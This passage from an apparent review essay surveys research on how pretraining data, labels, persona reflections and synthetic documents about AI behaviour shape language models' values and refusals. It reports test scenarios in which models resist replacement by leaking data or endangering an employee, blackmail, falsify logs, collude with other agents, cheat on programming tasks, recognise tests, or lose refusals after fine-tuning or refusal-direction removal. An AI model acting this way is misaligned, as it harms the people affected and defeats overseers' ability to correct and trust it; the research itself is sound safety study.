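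A model that can't recognise harm may also be harder to train to refuse it, which would explain the results of Longpre and colleagues and of Li and colleagues. Rathi and Radford's models seem to be a counterexample. After training to refuse medical questions, the model that had seen placeholders refused new medical questions about twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered text, and still answered ordinary ones. Filtering whole documents worked badly because that model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

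Rathi and Radford argue that their result doesn't contradict the work on toxicity. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to notice words it has hardly trained on, but toxic text mostly uses familiar words, so the model has to understand how they are used. As evidence, they found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered models, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Requests for help with deception or harassment usually use everyday language, so a model would need the kind of recognition that toxicity filtering weakens.

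This would also make it matter when researchers measure a model. Tice and colleagues' figures come from base models, which had not been trained to refuse requests. Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues also found that, before any correction, models trained on less toxic text produced less toxic output. Minder and colleagues tested models after post-training, when poor recognition could cancel the benefit. The studies differ in too many other ways, including the text they removed and the behaviour they tested, to show that timing explains their different results.

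Filters can also fail because text that describes a harmful act may condemn it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 documents about fraud condemn it and 30 approve of it. A filter that removes 80% of each group leaves 14 condemning documents and 6 approving ones. A model trained on what remains would learn less about fraud, but the balance of attitudes in its corpus would be the same. As with the filters that remove some groups' text, the balance shifts only if one side loses a larger share, and a classifier that reacts to the subject or to offensive words may remove both sides equally. Researchers could test this by removing only the approving text from one corpus and only the condemning text from another, then comparing models trained on each, but none of these studies does so.

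Tice and colleagues' filter also selected largely by subject, removing general discussion of AI as well as negative portrayals of intelligent machines. The removed text was about the kind of character the model was later asked to play, so without most of it, the model had to predict an AI assistant's choices from text about other characters. If those characters behave better than the AI systems in fiction and safety research, misaligned choices should fall. The filter may also have worked by removing knowledge. A model trained on little text about AI systems avoiding shutdown may not infer why an AI would choose the misaligned option. The scores can't show whether a model rejects a scheme or fails to understand it.

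### What this means for the three views

Li and colleagues' DPO results fit neither the corpus view nor the later-training view well. After identical preference training, the model pretrained on the corpus with more abuse had a toxicity score of 27.5, while the other model scored 38.9. Preference training therefore did not simply give both models the same behaviour, and the corpus view predicts the opposite ranking for finished assistants.

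The repertoire view can explain this result more easily. If post-training selects among characters, it should work better when the model clearly distinguishes an abusive character from a civil one. But the view didn't clearly predict the result, because someone who held it could just as reasonably have expected thousands of abusive posts to make an abusive Assistant more likely. The view better explains why the findings of Tice and colleagues differ from those of Minder and colleagues, because text about AI bears directly on what the Assistant is like, while most other harmful text does not.

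The experiments on biology and medicine don't help decide between the three views. All of them imply that a model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, and that deleting facts from the corpus will leave it ignorant of them. A developer can therefore trust *Deep Ignorance* as a guide to keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model without expecting the same method to improve its values.

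## Labelling text during pretraining, and whether early training matters more

Filtering abusive text out of a corpus makes the model worse at recognising abuse. Developers can avoid this by keeping the objectionable text and labelling it, so that the model learns both what the attitude is and that it is considered bad. The method relies on conditional frequency, which here means how often a kind of text appears after a given label. Even if insults remain just as common in the corpus, an ideal predictor will give them almost no probability after a label meaning "good" if they always follow a label meaning "bad" in training.

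### Good and bad labels

In an early test, reported in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They tried to reduce three kinds of unwanted output: toxic comments, personal information such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Despite the paper's title, software rather than people rated the text. A classifier scored toxicity, and other programs counted personal details and style violations.

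Their most successful method, conditional training, has five steps:

1. Split each document into segments (sentences of prose or lines of code).
2. Score each segment automatically.
3. Put a "good" token in front of segments that reach a threshold and a "bad" token in front of the rest.
4. Train on the labelled text with ordinary next-token prediction.
5. When using the model, start its text with the good token.

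By Bayes' rule, an ideal predictor that starts from the good token gives a piece of text the probability

p(text | good) = p(text) × p(good | text) / p(good)

This has the same form as the reweighting formula, with p(good | text) in place of exp(βr). Korbak's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, therefore extends the Bayesian reading of RL to labelled pretraining.

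Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are toxic, and the classifier labels 95 of them bad, along with 5 harmless ones. Of the 900 sentences labelled good, 5 are toxic, so an ideal predictor prompted with the good token would produce toxic sentences about 0.6% of the time, instead of 10%. Deleting the 100 sentences labelled bad would give the same rate. Any advantage of labels over filtering must therefore come from what a real network learns from the bad text, such as facts, grammar and how to tell bad text from good.

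Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and four other objectives. Filtering dropped the lowest-scoring documents and repeated the others. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of each token in a bad segment. Reward-weighted regression gave high-scoring segments more weight in the loss. Advantage-weighted regression based the weight on how far a score exceeded the model's own estimate of it.

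Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model scored slightly higher on a language-understanding test than one pretrained the ordinary way. Only conditional training offered one of the best available trade-offs between unwanted content and general ability in all three tasks. Other objectives did better on some measures. Filtering produced the fewest style violations and scored higher on a test of writing working code. The model trained with unlikelihood was by far the most resistant to prompts designed to provoke toxic text, but the least resistant to prompts that sought personal information. Under every method, the models' output kept getting worse through all ten rounds of attack.

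The researchers also switched ordinary models to conditional training after 50% or 90% of the data. For personal information, the final score was 0.0013 with labels from the start, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. But the models that started late saw far fewer labelled tokens, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on how much feedback a model receives.

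### Rewriting and tagging harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined several treatments of harmful text to build SafeLM, the 1.7-billion-parameter model whose filtering the previous section mentioned. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 and used a language model to rewrite the harmful ones with explanations and context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. They turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then rewrote those dialogues as moral education articles.

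After standard safety training, nearly every version refused harmful requests. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models further on school mathematics problems, unrelated to safety.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
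| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Removing the unsafe text worsened the results, but adding it back in a different form improved them. But the refusal dialogues closely resemble the test, so their benefit may come more from practice at refusing than from a change in attitude.

Maini and colleagues also inserted a warning token at random positions in unsafe pretraining text. When the model writes, a search procedure compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to that token. The rate fell to 8.4% with this procedure, while a model trained with the token only during fine-tuning had a rate of about 30%. This comparison may overstate the value of early tagging, because the model given the token during pretraining seems to have also been trained on the rewritten text and refusals.

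Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, object that a randomly placed warning can come before the passage it is supposed to mark. They instead put a label after every segment of up to 100 words. An "unsafe" label also ends the text, so the model learns to stop. Because each label follows the segment it describes, the model practises judging what is already there rather than writing text to fit a label.

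To isolate the effect of pretraining, one experiment compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on verdicts in both pretraining and fine-tuning with one trained on them only in fine-tuning. The model that had verdicts in pretraining detected 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the other, but raised slightly more false alarms. The gap narrowed in larger models, which learned to classify responses better from fine-tuning alone.

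The same researchers built an artificial world of drugs and side effects to find out why filtering fails. They counted a text as harmful only if it started from a bad outcome and named a drug that causes it. A model that had never seen such text could still work out the answer by reversing harmless statements about side effects. When attackers wrote the first word of its reply, it complied with 31% of harmful requests. The rate was 43% for a model trained on rewritten versions of the harmful text, and 8% for one trained with both filtering and verdicts. Deleting every mention of a bad outcome also stopped the attacks, but accuracy on ordinary questions dropped from 73% to 54%.

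In the full-sized experiment, much of the protection depended on the developer's control over fine-tuning. When attackers could train on harmful examples without restriction, their success rate rose from 7% to 79.5%.

### A persona that comments on the corpus

All these labels classify text without identifying whose judgement they express. Minder and colleagues' method, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, attributes judgements to a character with stated values, who comments on the corpus in the first person while the model learns from it.

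The researchers scored a corpus of 500 billion tokens with SafeLM's classifier. They selected every document it rated harmful and a random set of benign documents with the same total number of tokens. Together, these made up about 10% of the documents in the corpus. A language model with a constitution in its prompt then wrote a short reflection on each selected document, citing relevant articles of the constitution. The reflections average 53 tokens and add 0.55% to the corpus.

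The researchers inserted each reflection at a random point in its document, preceded by the marker that will later open the assistant's turn in a chat. They prevented the model from using the reflection when predicting the rest of the document, so it learns the original text as if nothing had been inserted. It also learns how one particular speaker responds to that text.

They trained five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters:

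| Version | Reflections |
|---|---|
| Vanilla | None |
| Filtered | None, and no training on harmful documents |
| Early | Throughout pretraining |
| Midtraining | Only in the last tenth of pretraining |
| Both | Throughout, then again in midtraining |

The early and midtraining versions learned to predict exactly the same tokens, so comparing them controls for the amount of training data better than Korbak and colleagues' comparison did. All five then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations. The model that wrote the reflections also wrote the answers, with the same constitution in its prompt.

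In one test, models had to choose which of four actions complied with the constitution. Another used two-option dilemmas that the training never targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking it. A third set of tests used eight kinds of "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model to comply with a harmful request.

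The early versions did best on the constitution and the dilemmas. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others put learning and creativity first. The researchers had also trained 1.7-billion-parameter versions on 100 billion tokens. Early reflections had a larger advantage over midtraining reflections in the bigger models.

| Test | Advantage of early reflections, smaller models | Larger models |
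|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the risky option in dilemmas | About 4 points | 19 points |
| Hard questions about the constitution | About 7 points | 14 points |
| All questions about the constitution | Positive | About the same |
| Resisting jailbreaks | None | None |

The larger early model's rate of risky choices was also 18 points lower than the vanilla model's, so reflections in midtraining alone did not improve performance on the dilemmas. But they were enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks, where the midtraining model matched or slightly beat the early one. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to reflections strengthens refusal.

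The growth with scale is encouraging for the method, but it is based on two model sizes that differ in both parameters and training data, with one random seed. When the team posted preliminary results from the smaller models, readers doubted that the gap between early and midtraining reflections was statistically significant. Early reflections had an advantage in resisting jailbreaks, but mostly because of one of the five benchmarks, and some of the confidence intervals the team later added overlapped. That advantage did not appear in the full study. The 19-point gap in the dilemmas is much larger, but it also needs to be replicated.

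The dilemma and constitution scores come from the probabilities the models gave to each option, because models of this size often hedged or refused when they wrote freely. These scores have the usual limits of forced-choice tests.

### Persona binding

The assistant did not automatically adopt the values in the reflections. When Minder and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the same prompts but used the original datasets' answers, which don't sound like the persona, the early model lost its advantage in the dilemmas. Fine-tuning has to connect the assistant to the character from pretraining, a step they call "persona binding". Answers that matched the persona in style and content achieved this, while reusing the marker from pretraining made little difference. Scores on the constitution and on jailbreaks depended much less on this match.

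One explanation is that the other answers selected a different character, as the repertoire view would predict. Another is that fine-tuning on any dissimilar text would have overwritten the values. A further experiment supports the first explanation. For each of five articles of the constitution, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited it. The vanilla model had then never encountered the article, and it never cited it. The early model still cited it at 21% of its usual rate, on average. Fine-tuning on some of the character's habits had brought back another habit that no fine-tuning example showed, much as training on insecure code can bring out unrelated malice. However, a model could cite an article without giving weight to its content.

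Tests on the smaller models suggest that the reflections' point of view matters. When the researchers wrote them in the third person, scores on the constitution stayed close to the vanilla model's. Plain summaries of the documents did no better, so the benefit doesn't come just from adding well-written text. Scores also stayed close to vanilla when the model trained on the reflections without the harmful documents. It apparently needed to learn both the harmful text and the response to it, which is the original argument for labelling.

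The models that saw reflections early in pretraining also kept their advantage on values after some treatments that weakened refusals. After fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples, the models complied with 20% to 60% of harmful requests on one benchmark, up from about 2%, whether or not they had seen early reflections. Their choices in the dilemmas also got worse, but the early versions still chose best. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data largely prevented both kinds of damage. In another test, the researchers removed the direction in the models' activations that controls refusal. The models with reflections lost the most resistance to jailbreaks, but the early versions still gave the best answers on values.

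None of these models went through RL, and Minder and colleagues say that whether persona binding survives RL is an open problem. They nevertheless conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". Their experiments show only that fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations didn't install these values in small models. In the opinion experiments by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning alone moved a larger model's answers from one political side to the other, although the questions were close to the training data.

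### Does starting early matter, or only training for longer?

Other studies of timing have found less consistent results. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM's data and a training run of 600 billion tokens. They added the rewritten text, refusals and warning tokens at the start, after 20% of the run, after 60%, or never. Until these were added, the model trained only on safe text.

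With ordinary text generation, the safest models were usually those whose safety data was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. After further training on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. Starting at 0% worked best when the search procedure used the warning token to steer the model, and it also made safe and unsafe text easiest to separate in the model's activations. Sam and colleagues suggest that warnings become reliable signals only after long training, while refusals and explanations may work better once the model has a basic grasp of language.

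Minder and colleagues cite this study as evidence that earlier interventions produce more robust models, but it supports that claim only in some conditions. Models that started on the safety data earlier also saw more of it, but the safest models were often not the ones that saw the most, so quantity can't explain the whole pattern.

The evidence for starting early is more consistent for teaching a specialised subject. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) mixed chemistry, symbolic music or mathematical proofs into the pretraining of a billion-parameter model, at up to 5% of tokens. They then fine-tuned the model on the same material until it stopped improving. Early mixing lowered the final loss by 0.8% to 2.0% compared with fine-tuning alone. Adding general text to the fine-tuning data, a common way to limit forgetting, did not eliminate the difference.

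Baek and colleagues think that the surrounding web text stops the model from memorising the specialised documents, even after dozens of repetitions. A late start was still better for a dataset of 30 million tokens, because spreading so little text over a long run meant repeating it too often. In a translation experiment, they also found that early mixing helped less when the corpus already contained plenty of related text. If values work similarly, early mixing should help more with an unusual written constitution than with an opinion that is already common on the web.

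Early exposure can also help a model retain what it learns in later training. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, mixed some of the data for a later training stage into pretraining. Models with and without this mixing performed almost equally after the later stage, but those with it forgot less when they were then trained on an unrelated subject. When the total amount of this data was fixed, saving all of it for the later stage gave the best immediate performance, while moving some into pretraining gave better retention. The experiments measured how well models predicted text about music or followed instructions, so they don't directly concern values. But they show that two assistants with equal scores on release can differ in how well they retain what they learned.

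In all these studies, a model that started early also kept receiving the material through the rest of pretraining. The experiments therefore compare long, spread-out exposure with short, late exposure, and do not show that the first months of training are especially important. In Minder and colleagues' comparison, midtraining also coincides with the period when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, falls to zero. The early model saw most of its reflections while the rate was at its highest. The same text may have had less effect in midtraining because each example changed the model less.

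An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one model its reflections only in the first tenth of pretraining, and another only in a middle tenth at the full learning rate. If the first model kept its values through hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text, early training would have a lasting effect of its own. If it lost them, long exposure would be the better explanation.

### What timing means for the three views

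Minder and colleagues' early and midtraining models learned to predict the same tokens but chose differently in the dilemmas. Real networks therefore can't literally be ideal predictors or persona mixtures, because the order of the training data makes no difference to either. Shuffling a corpus doesn't change the frequencies an ideal predictor learns, and multiplying the same likelihoods in any order gives the same persona weights.

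The corpus view can accommodate this by saying that the corpus and its schedule together set the values. It correctly predicted that the corpus would affect the finished model: adding 0.55% to the corpus changed the model's choices after identical post-training. But it also predicted that ordinary post-training would hardly matter, and replacing the fine-tuning answers removed the early model's special advantage in the dilemmas. Together, these results fit the raw-material claim better, because the early reflections made a set of values available and fine-tuning determined whether the assistant would express them.

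The repertoire view doesn't yet explain why the vanilla model did worse. Web text already contains many truthful and fair-minded people, and the vanilla model had the same fine-tuning on the persona's answers as the others. If later training only has to select a suitable character, that fine-tuning should have been enough. Perhaps few of those people ever speak as an AI facing an AI's dilemmas, or perhaps a small model can't combine their traits into a consistent character from 300,000 examples. Either way, selection seems to work much better when the corpus contains the whole character rather than just its separate traits.

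Refusals fit the later-training view best. Midtraining was enough to strengthen them, a few safety examples in fine-tuning had a large effect, and unrelated training quickly weakened them. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason for the difference. It studied models trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on text that didn't use some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. If values and refusals work the same way, recent training largely controls what an assistant does by default, while earlier training has more influence on what remains when that default breaks down.

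## Adding documents about AI behaviour, and whether the effect lasts

People have written a lot about what intelligent machines might do, and much of it is alarming. Fictional AI systems turn on their makers, and safety researchers describe systems that deceive their developers or resist shutdown. A language model draws partly on this text when it writes an AI assistant's next words. The hypothesis of *self-fulfilling misalignment* is that models behave worse as a result. Tice and colleagues take the term from a 2025 essay by Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher. Turner has said the idea is still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

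The hypothesis is a version of the corpus view based on conditional frequency. Text in which an AI system makes a choice should matter a lot, and text about gardening hardly at all. Tice and colleagues use the term *alignment prior* for the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it acts as a given persona. If they are right, developers could improve a model by adding text about well-behaved AI systems, without removing anything.

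### Good and bad examples in pretraining

Tice and colleagues trained four models, each on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. One model had a default corpus, and another had a corpus with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had the default corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems facing high-stakes decisions chose the misaligned action, while in the other's they chose the aligned one. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, science fiction and film summaries, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

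The researchers based these documents on their own test. Of its 4,174 scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and each of these scenarios had roughly 2,800 documents of each kind. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no documents written about them, so they show whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the added text.

The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The post-trained models had a system prompt describing each as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

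| Corpus | Base model, article questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

In the base models, alignment documents had a large effect, about as large on the held-out questions as on the article questions. Misalignment documents added only six points on the article questions and nothing on the held-out ones. A model that guessed would score 50%, so neither the default model nor the one with misalignment documents clearly preferred misaligned actions. They mainly lacked the strong preference for aligned actions that the alignment documents produced.

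A reader of an earlier draft by Tice and colleagues suspected that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test questions. The results on held-out questions are partial evidence against this. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same kinds of risk, so the held-out questions still resemble the documents much more than real tasks would.

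Results with other kinds of text add to the suspicion. The researchers tried novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, and about 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both were far less effective than the targeted documents. The researchers suggest that most of the words in stories describe plot and scenery, and that a model of this size may not be able to apply lessons from everyday kindness to high-stakes decisions.

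The change also looks fairly narrow on personality questionnaires. The alignment documents lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly affected five broader traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Post-training then removed most of the differences in the negative traits. On the repertoire view, a model that had learned a more virtuous character should have improved on more than AI dilemmas. It seems more likely that the model learned an expectation about what AI systems do in particular situations.

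### What remained after post-training

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The gap between the default model and the one trained with alignment documents shrank from 36 points to 24 on the article questions and from 34 to 24 on the held-out questions, so about 70% of the effect survived. The finished models differed only in their corpora, so this is among the best evidence for the corpus view.

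However, the safety examples in this post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic or dangerous content, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the model with alignment documents became slightly less aligned after post-training when it had no system prompt, with its misalignment rate rising from 9% to 13%. The documents' effect might not have survived post-training that targeted deception and power-seeking.

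The default model is also a weak baseline. With the same system prompt, the released OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters scored 8% and 13%, though neither was trained on these documents. Tice and colleagues took most of their post-training data from Olmo 3, which also had RL and more than ten times as much base training. Ordinary training can evidently reach about the same score without special documents, so the default model's 34% may reflect its small training run as much as what people write about AI.

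The model trained on misalignment documents is harder to explain. It went from 51% to 21%, well below the default model's 34%. If misalignment were self-fulfilling, it should have remained worse than the default. Tice and colleagues point to the experiments in which toxic text made models easier to detoxify. A model that has seen many examples of scheming may represent it more distinctly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress.

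That explanation may be right, but the model's score had already dropped substantially before post-training, early in midtraining, even though the share of misalignment documents stayed the same. The researchers have no clear explanation for this earlier drop, and they can't rule out chance because they trained only one model on each corpus.

### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in midtraining, or only in a final stage of a billion tokens after midtraining. Each late version had about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, an eleventh of what the models in the main experiment saw. These are the results on the article questions, with the same system prompt after post-training:

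| Documents and timing | Base model | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misalignment, midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misalignment, final stage only | 74% | 43% |
| Alignment, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Alignment, midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Alignment, final stage only | 1% | 9% |

Alignment documents added in the final stage of training changed the base models more than those spread throughout training, despite being far fewer. After post-training, the late documents did as well as the others. Developers can therefore add such documents to an existing base model instead of training a new one. Average scores on seven general benchmarks fell by only two to four points, whatever the timing.

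The late misalignment documents left the finished models worse than the default, as the hypothesis predicts. This makes the 21% result even stranger, because the same kind of document had opposite effects depending on when it was added. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that a model needs long exposure to learn a distinct representation of scheming, while short, late exposure mostly changes what it expects an AI to do.

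Discussion of AI is spread across the web, so models are normally trained on it throughout pretraining. In the experiment closest to this situation, extra misalignment documents did no lasting harm. The evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes finished models worse therefore comes mainly from the filtered corpus, where the difference after post-training was six points on the article questions and eight on the held-out ones. This difference could also reflect the filter's other effects, such as a poorer understanding of the scenarios.

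Tice and colleagues checked whether the models would return to their earlier behaviour with more training, as elasticity predicts. They fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly where post-training had left them. Their earlier draft had reported the opposite after about 120 million tokens, with different synthetic data and different models. The later result counts against elasticity, but the disagreement shows how much these findings can depend on the details of training.

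The alignment documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four models became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the rest. The persona mixture offers a simple explanation. In the earlier illustration, each example of insecure code tripled the odds of the malicious persona against the careless one. If a better corpus cut the malicious persona's starting odds to a tenth, about two more examples would cancel the reduction.

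### A test with reasoning training

These models were small and weren't trained with RL. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used the same set of synthetic documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 alignment documents, or about 340 million tokens, another on the same number of misalignment documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the documents' effect.

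On the multiple-choice questions of Tice and colleagues, the model trained with alignment documents made the most aligned choices, as expected, followed by the model with no added documents and then the one with misalignment documents. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three models made aligned choices far more often than the models in that study.

The order did not hold in seven tests of chat behaviour, which included real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tend to elicit deception. The models trained on alignment documents and on misalignment documents both scored at least as well as the model trained on neither. They clearly differed from each other on only two tests. The alignment model did better in a blackmail scenario, and the misalignment model did better on questions that required sustained concern for people's wellbeing.

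The agentic tests included opportunities to break rules secretly and programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The model trained with alignment documents did best on two individual tests, one about falsifying logs and one about colluding with another agent, and worst on a test about checking long documents.

If stories about treacherous AI systems help as much as stories about trustworthy ones, the behaviour they depict can't be the main reason they help. OpenAI suggests that both kinds make alignment failures more salient. A model that readily detects when honesty or oversight is at stake may learn good behaviour from RL more efficiently. OpenAI also raises the less welcome possibility that the documents made the model better at recognising tests.

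The original researchers largely accepted the salience explanation in their reply. But they stressed that the effect on similar questions had survived heavy RL, and that results had improved on some of the agentic tests closest to the documents' subject. They had also built the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, so a better dataset might have a larger effect.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain their different results. OpenAI trained on the synthetic documents alone, while Tice and colleagues mixed them with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues' post-training included more than 100,000 safety conversations, and OpenAI's had none. OpenAI's models also reasoned before answering, so they could revise an initial response. The amount of synthetic text is a less likely explanation, since Tice and colleagues got strong results from only 500 million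 tokens in the final stage.

The most interesting result for the three views may be that scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during RL that rewarded only mathematics, code and reasoning. The reweighting formula doesn't predict this if the rewards were neutral between good and bad behaviour. Either reasoning training makes a model better at working out what a decent answer is, or it changes the model's values in ways its designers never specified. In both cases, later training did more than the documents, which counts against the corpus view.

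### Documents that explain the examples

Tice and colleagues' documents described AI systems in general, and their post-training data had little to do with that subject. Documents may have more influence when they explain the examples the model is trained on next. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this using a model spec, a developer's written description of how a model should behave. They trained base models on synthetic documents discussing the spec, then fine-tuned them on conversations consistent with it.

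In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations in which the assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Before that, they trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a commitment to affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

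The persona mixture shows how this could work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after training on the affordability documents, the model assigns a 9% probability to the Assistant valuing affordability, 1% to it favouring American things, and 90% to it having neither value. An Assistant with either value would have a 90% chance of stating each cheese preference, and one with neither would have a 50% chance.

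| Cheese examples | Affordability | Pro-American | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| 10 | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The cheese examples fit affordability and patriotism equally well, so the ratio between them stays at 9 to 1. The examples only make both values more likely relative to having neither. The documents therefore determine which value the model learns, and the fine-tuning determines how strongly the model expresses it. This matches the finding that documents followed by cheese conversations had a larger effect than documents alone.

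Li and colleagues then tested a more serious case, "agentic misalignment", in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data consisted of simple one-turn conversations without tools or emails.

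Documents and fine-tuning together cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning cut the rates only to 48% and 14%. Documents alone were much less effective than the combination.

The documents' advantage shrank as the amount of fine-tuning data increased. Li and colleagues varied that amount from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, and models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same result. But at the top of the range, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents if the examples included reasoning. Both versions scored close to zero by then, so the test could no longer show a difference between them. At least for this model and test, the documents seem to have reduced the number of examples needed for a result that enough fine-tuning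 could also achieve without them.

Reasons also worked better than extra rules at preventing one failure, in which the model reinterprets its safety policy to justify a harmful action. This happened in 20% of cases when Qwen2.5-32B had learned a spec with only rules. Adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12%, while explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

This is close to what the raw-material claim predicts, since the documents contained an interpretation and fine-tuning made the model act on it. The experiments show that next-token training on documents can supply values. But because the developers wrote both the documents and the fine-tuning data, the experiments provide little evidence about whether a model's values come from the attitudes of people who write on the web.

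### When the examples disagree with the documents

In the cheese experiment, every example fitted both explanations, but real post-training data is messier. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a few examples fit only one. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews, or choose the cheapest crew.

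GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks motivated either by a charter or by profit. Ordinary instruction tuning followed, and then training on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

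The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. In the model with charter documents, charter choices fell from 90% to 13%, and in the other model, profit choices fell from 92% to 46%. The charter model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

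The mixture predicts this fragility. Examples that fit both motives don't weaken the documents' influence, but an example in which the motives conflict is evidence about which one the clerk has. Suppose the documents made the charter motive 1,000 times as likely as profit, and each conflicting example was nine times as likely under profit. Four such examples would make profit the more likely motive. The profit documents' influence may have lasted better because seeking a low price is familiar from ordinary text, while the charter was new to the model.

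The documents also had limited success in teaching rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples that required only five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53%, but Gemma 3 27B's only from 26% to 37%. These gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples. In another experiment with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning went on.

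Baines and colleagues used few random seeds, and a procedure for assigning crews is a poor proxy for honesty or care. But their result limits what developers can expect from model spec midtraining. It can determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples, but a developer who has accidentally rewarded the wrong thing shouldn't expect the documents to undo the effect.

Documents can sometimes limit the damage from fine-tuning on bad examples if the model is trained on them first. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave a 120-billion-parameter model a new token that stood for a "quarantine" context. They trained it on about 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave in this context but remain aligned outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with the token in the system prompt, and tested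 it without the token. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but not the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%.

The token had no meaning before midtraining, so the documents must have created the association. It is hard to describe this as selecting something web text had already supplied. However, the method was unreliable in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling those used in fine-tuning could bring the misbehaviour back. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, worked at least as well.

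### Constitutions, stories and reinforcement learning

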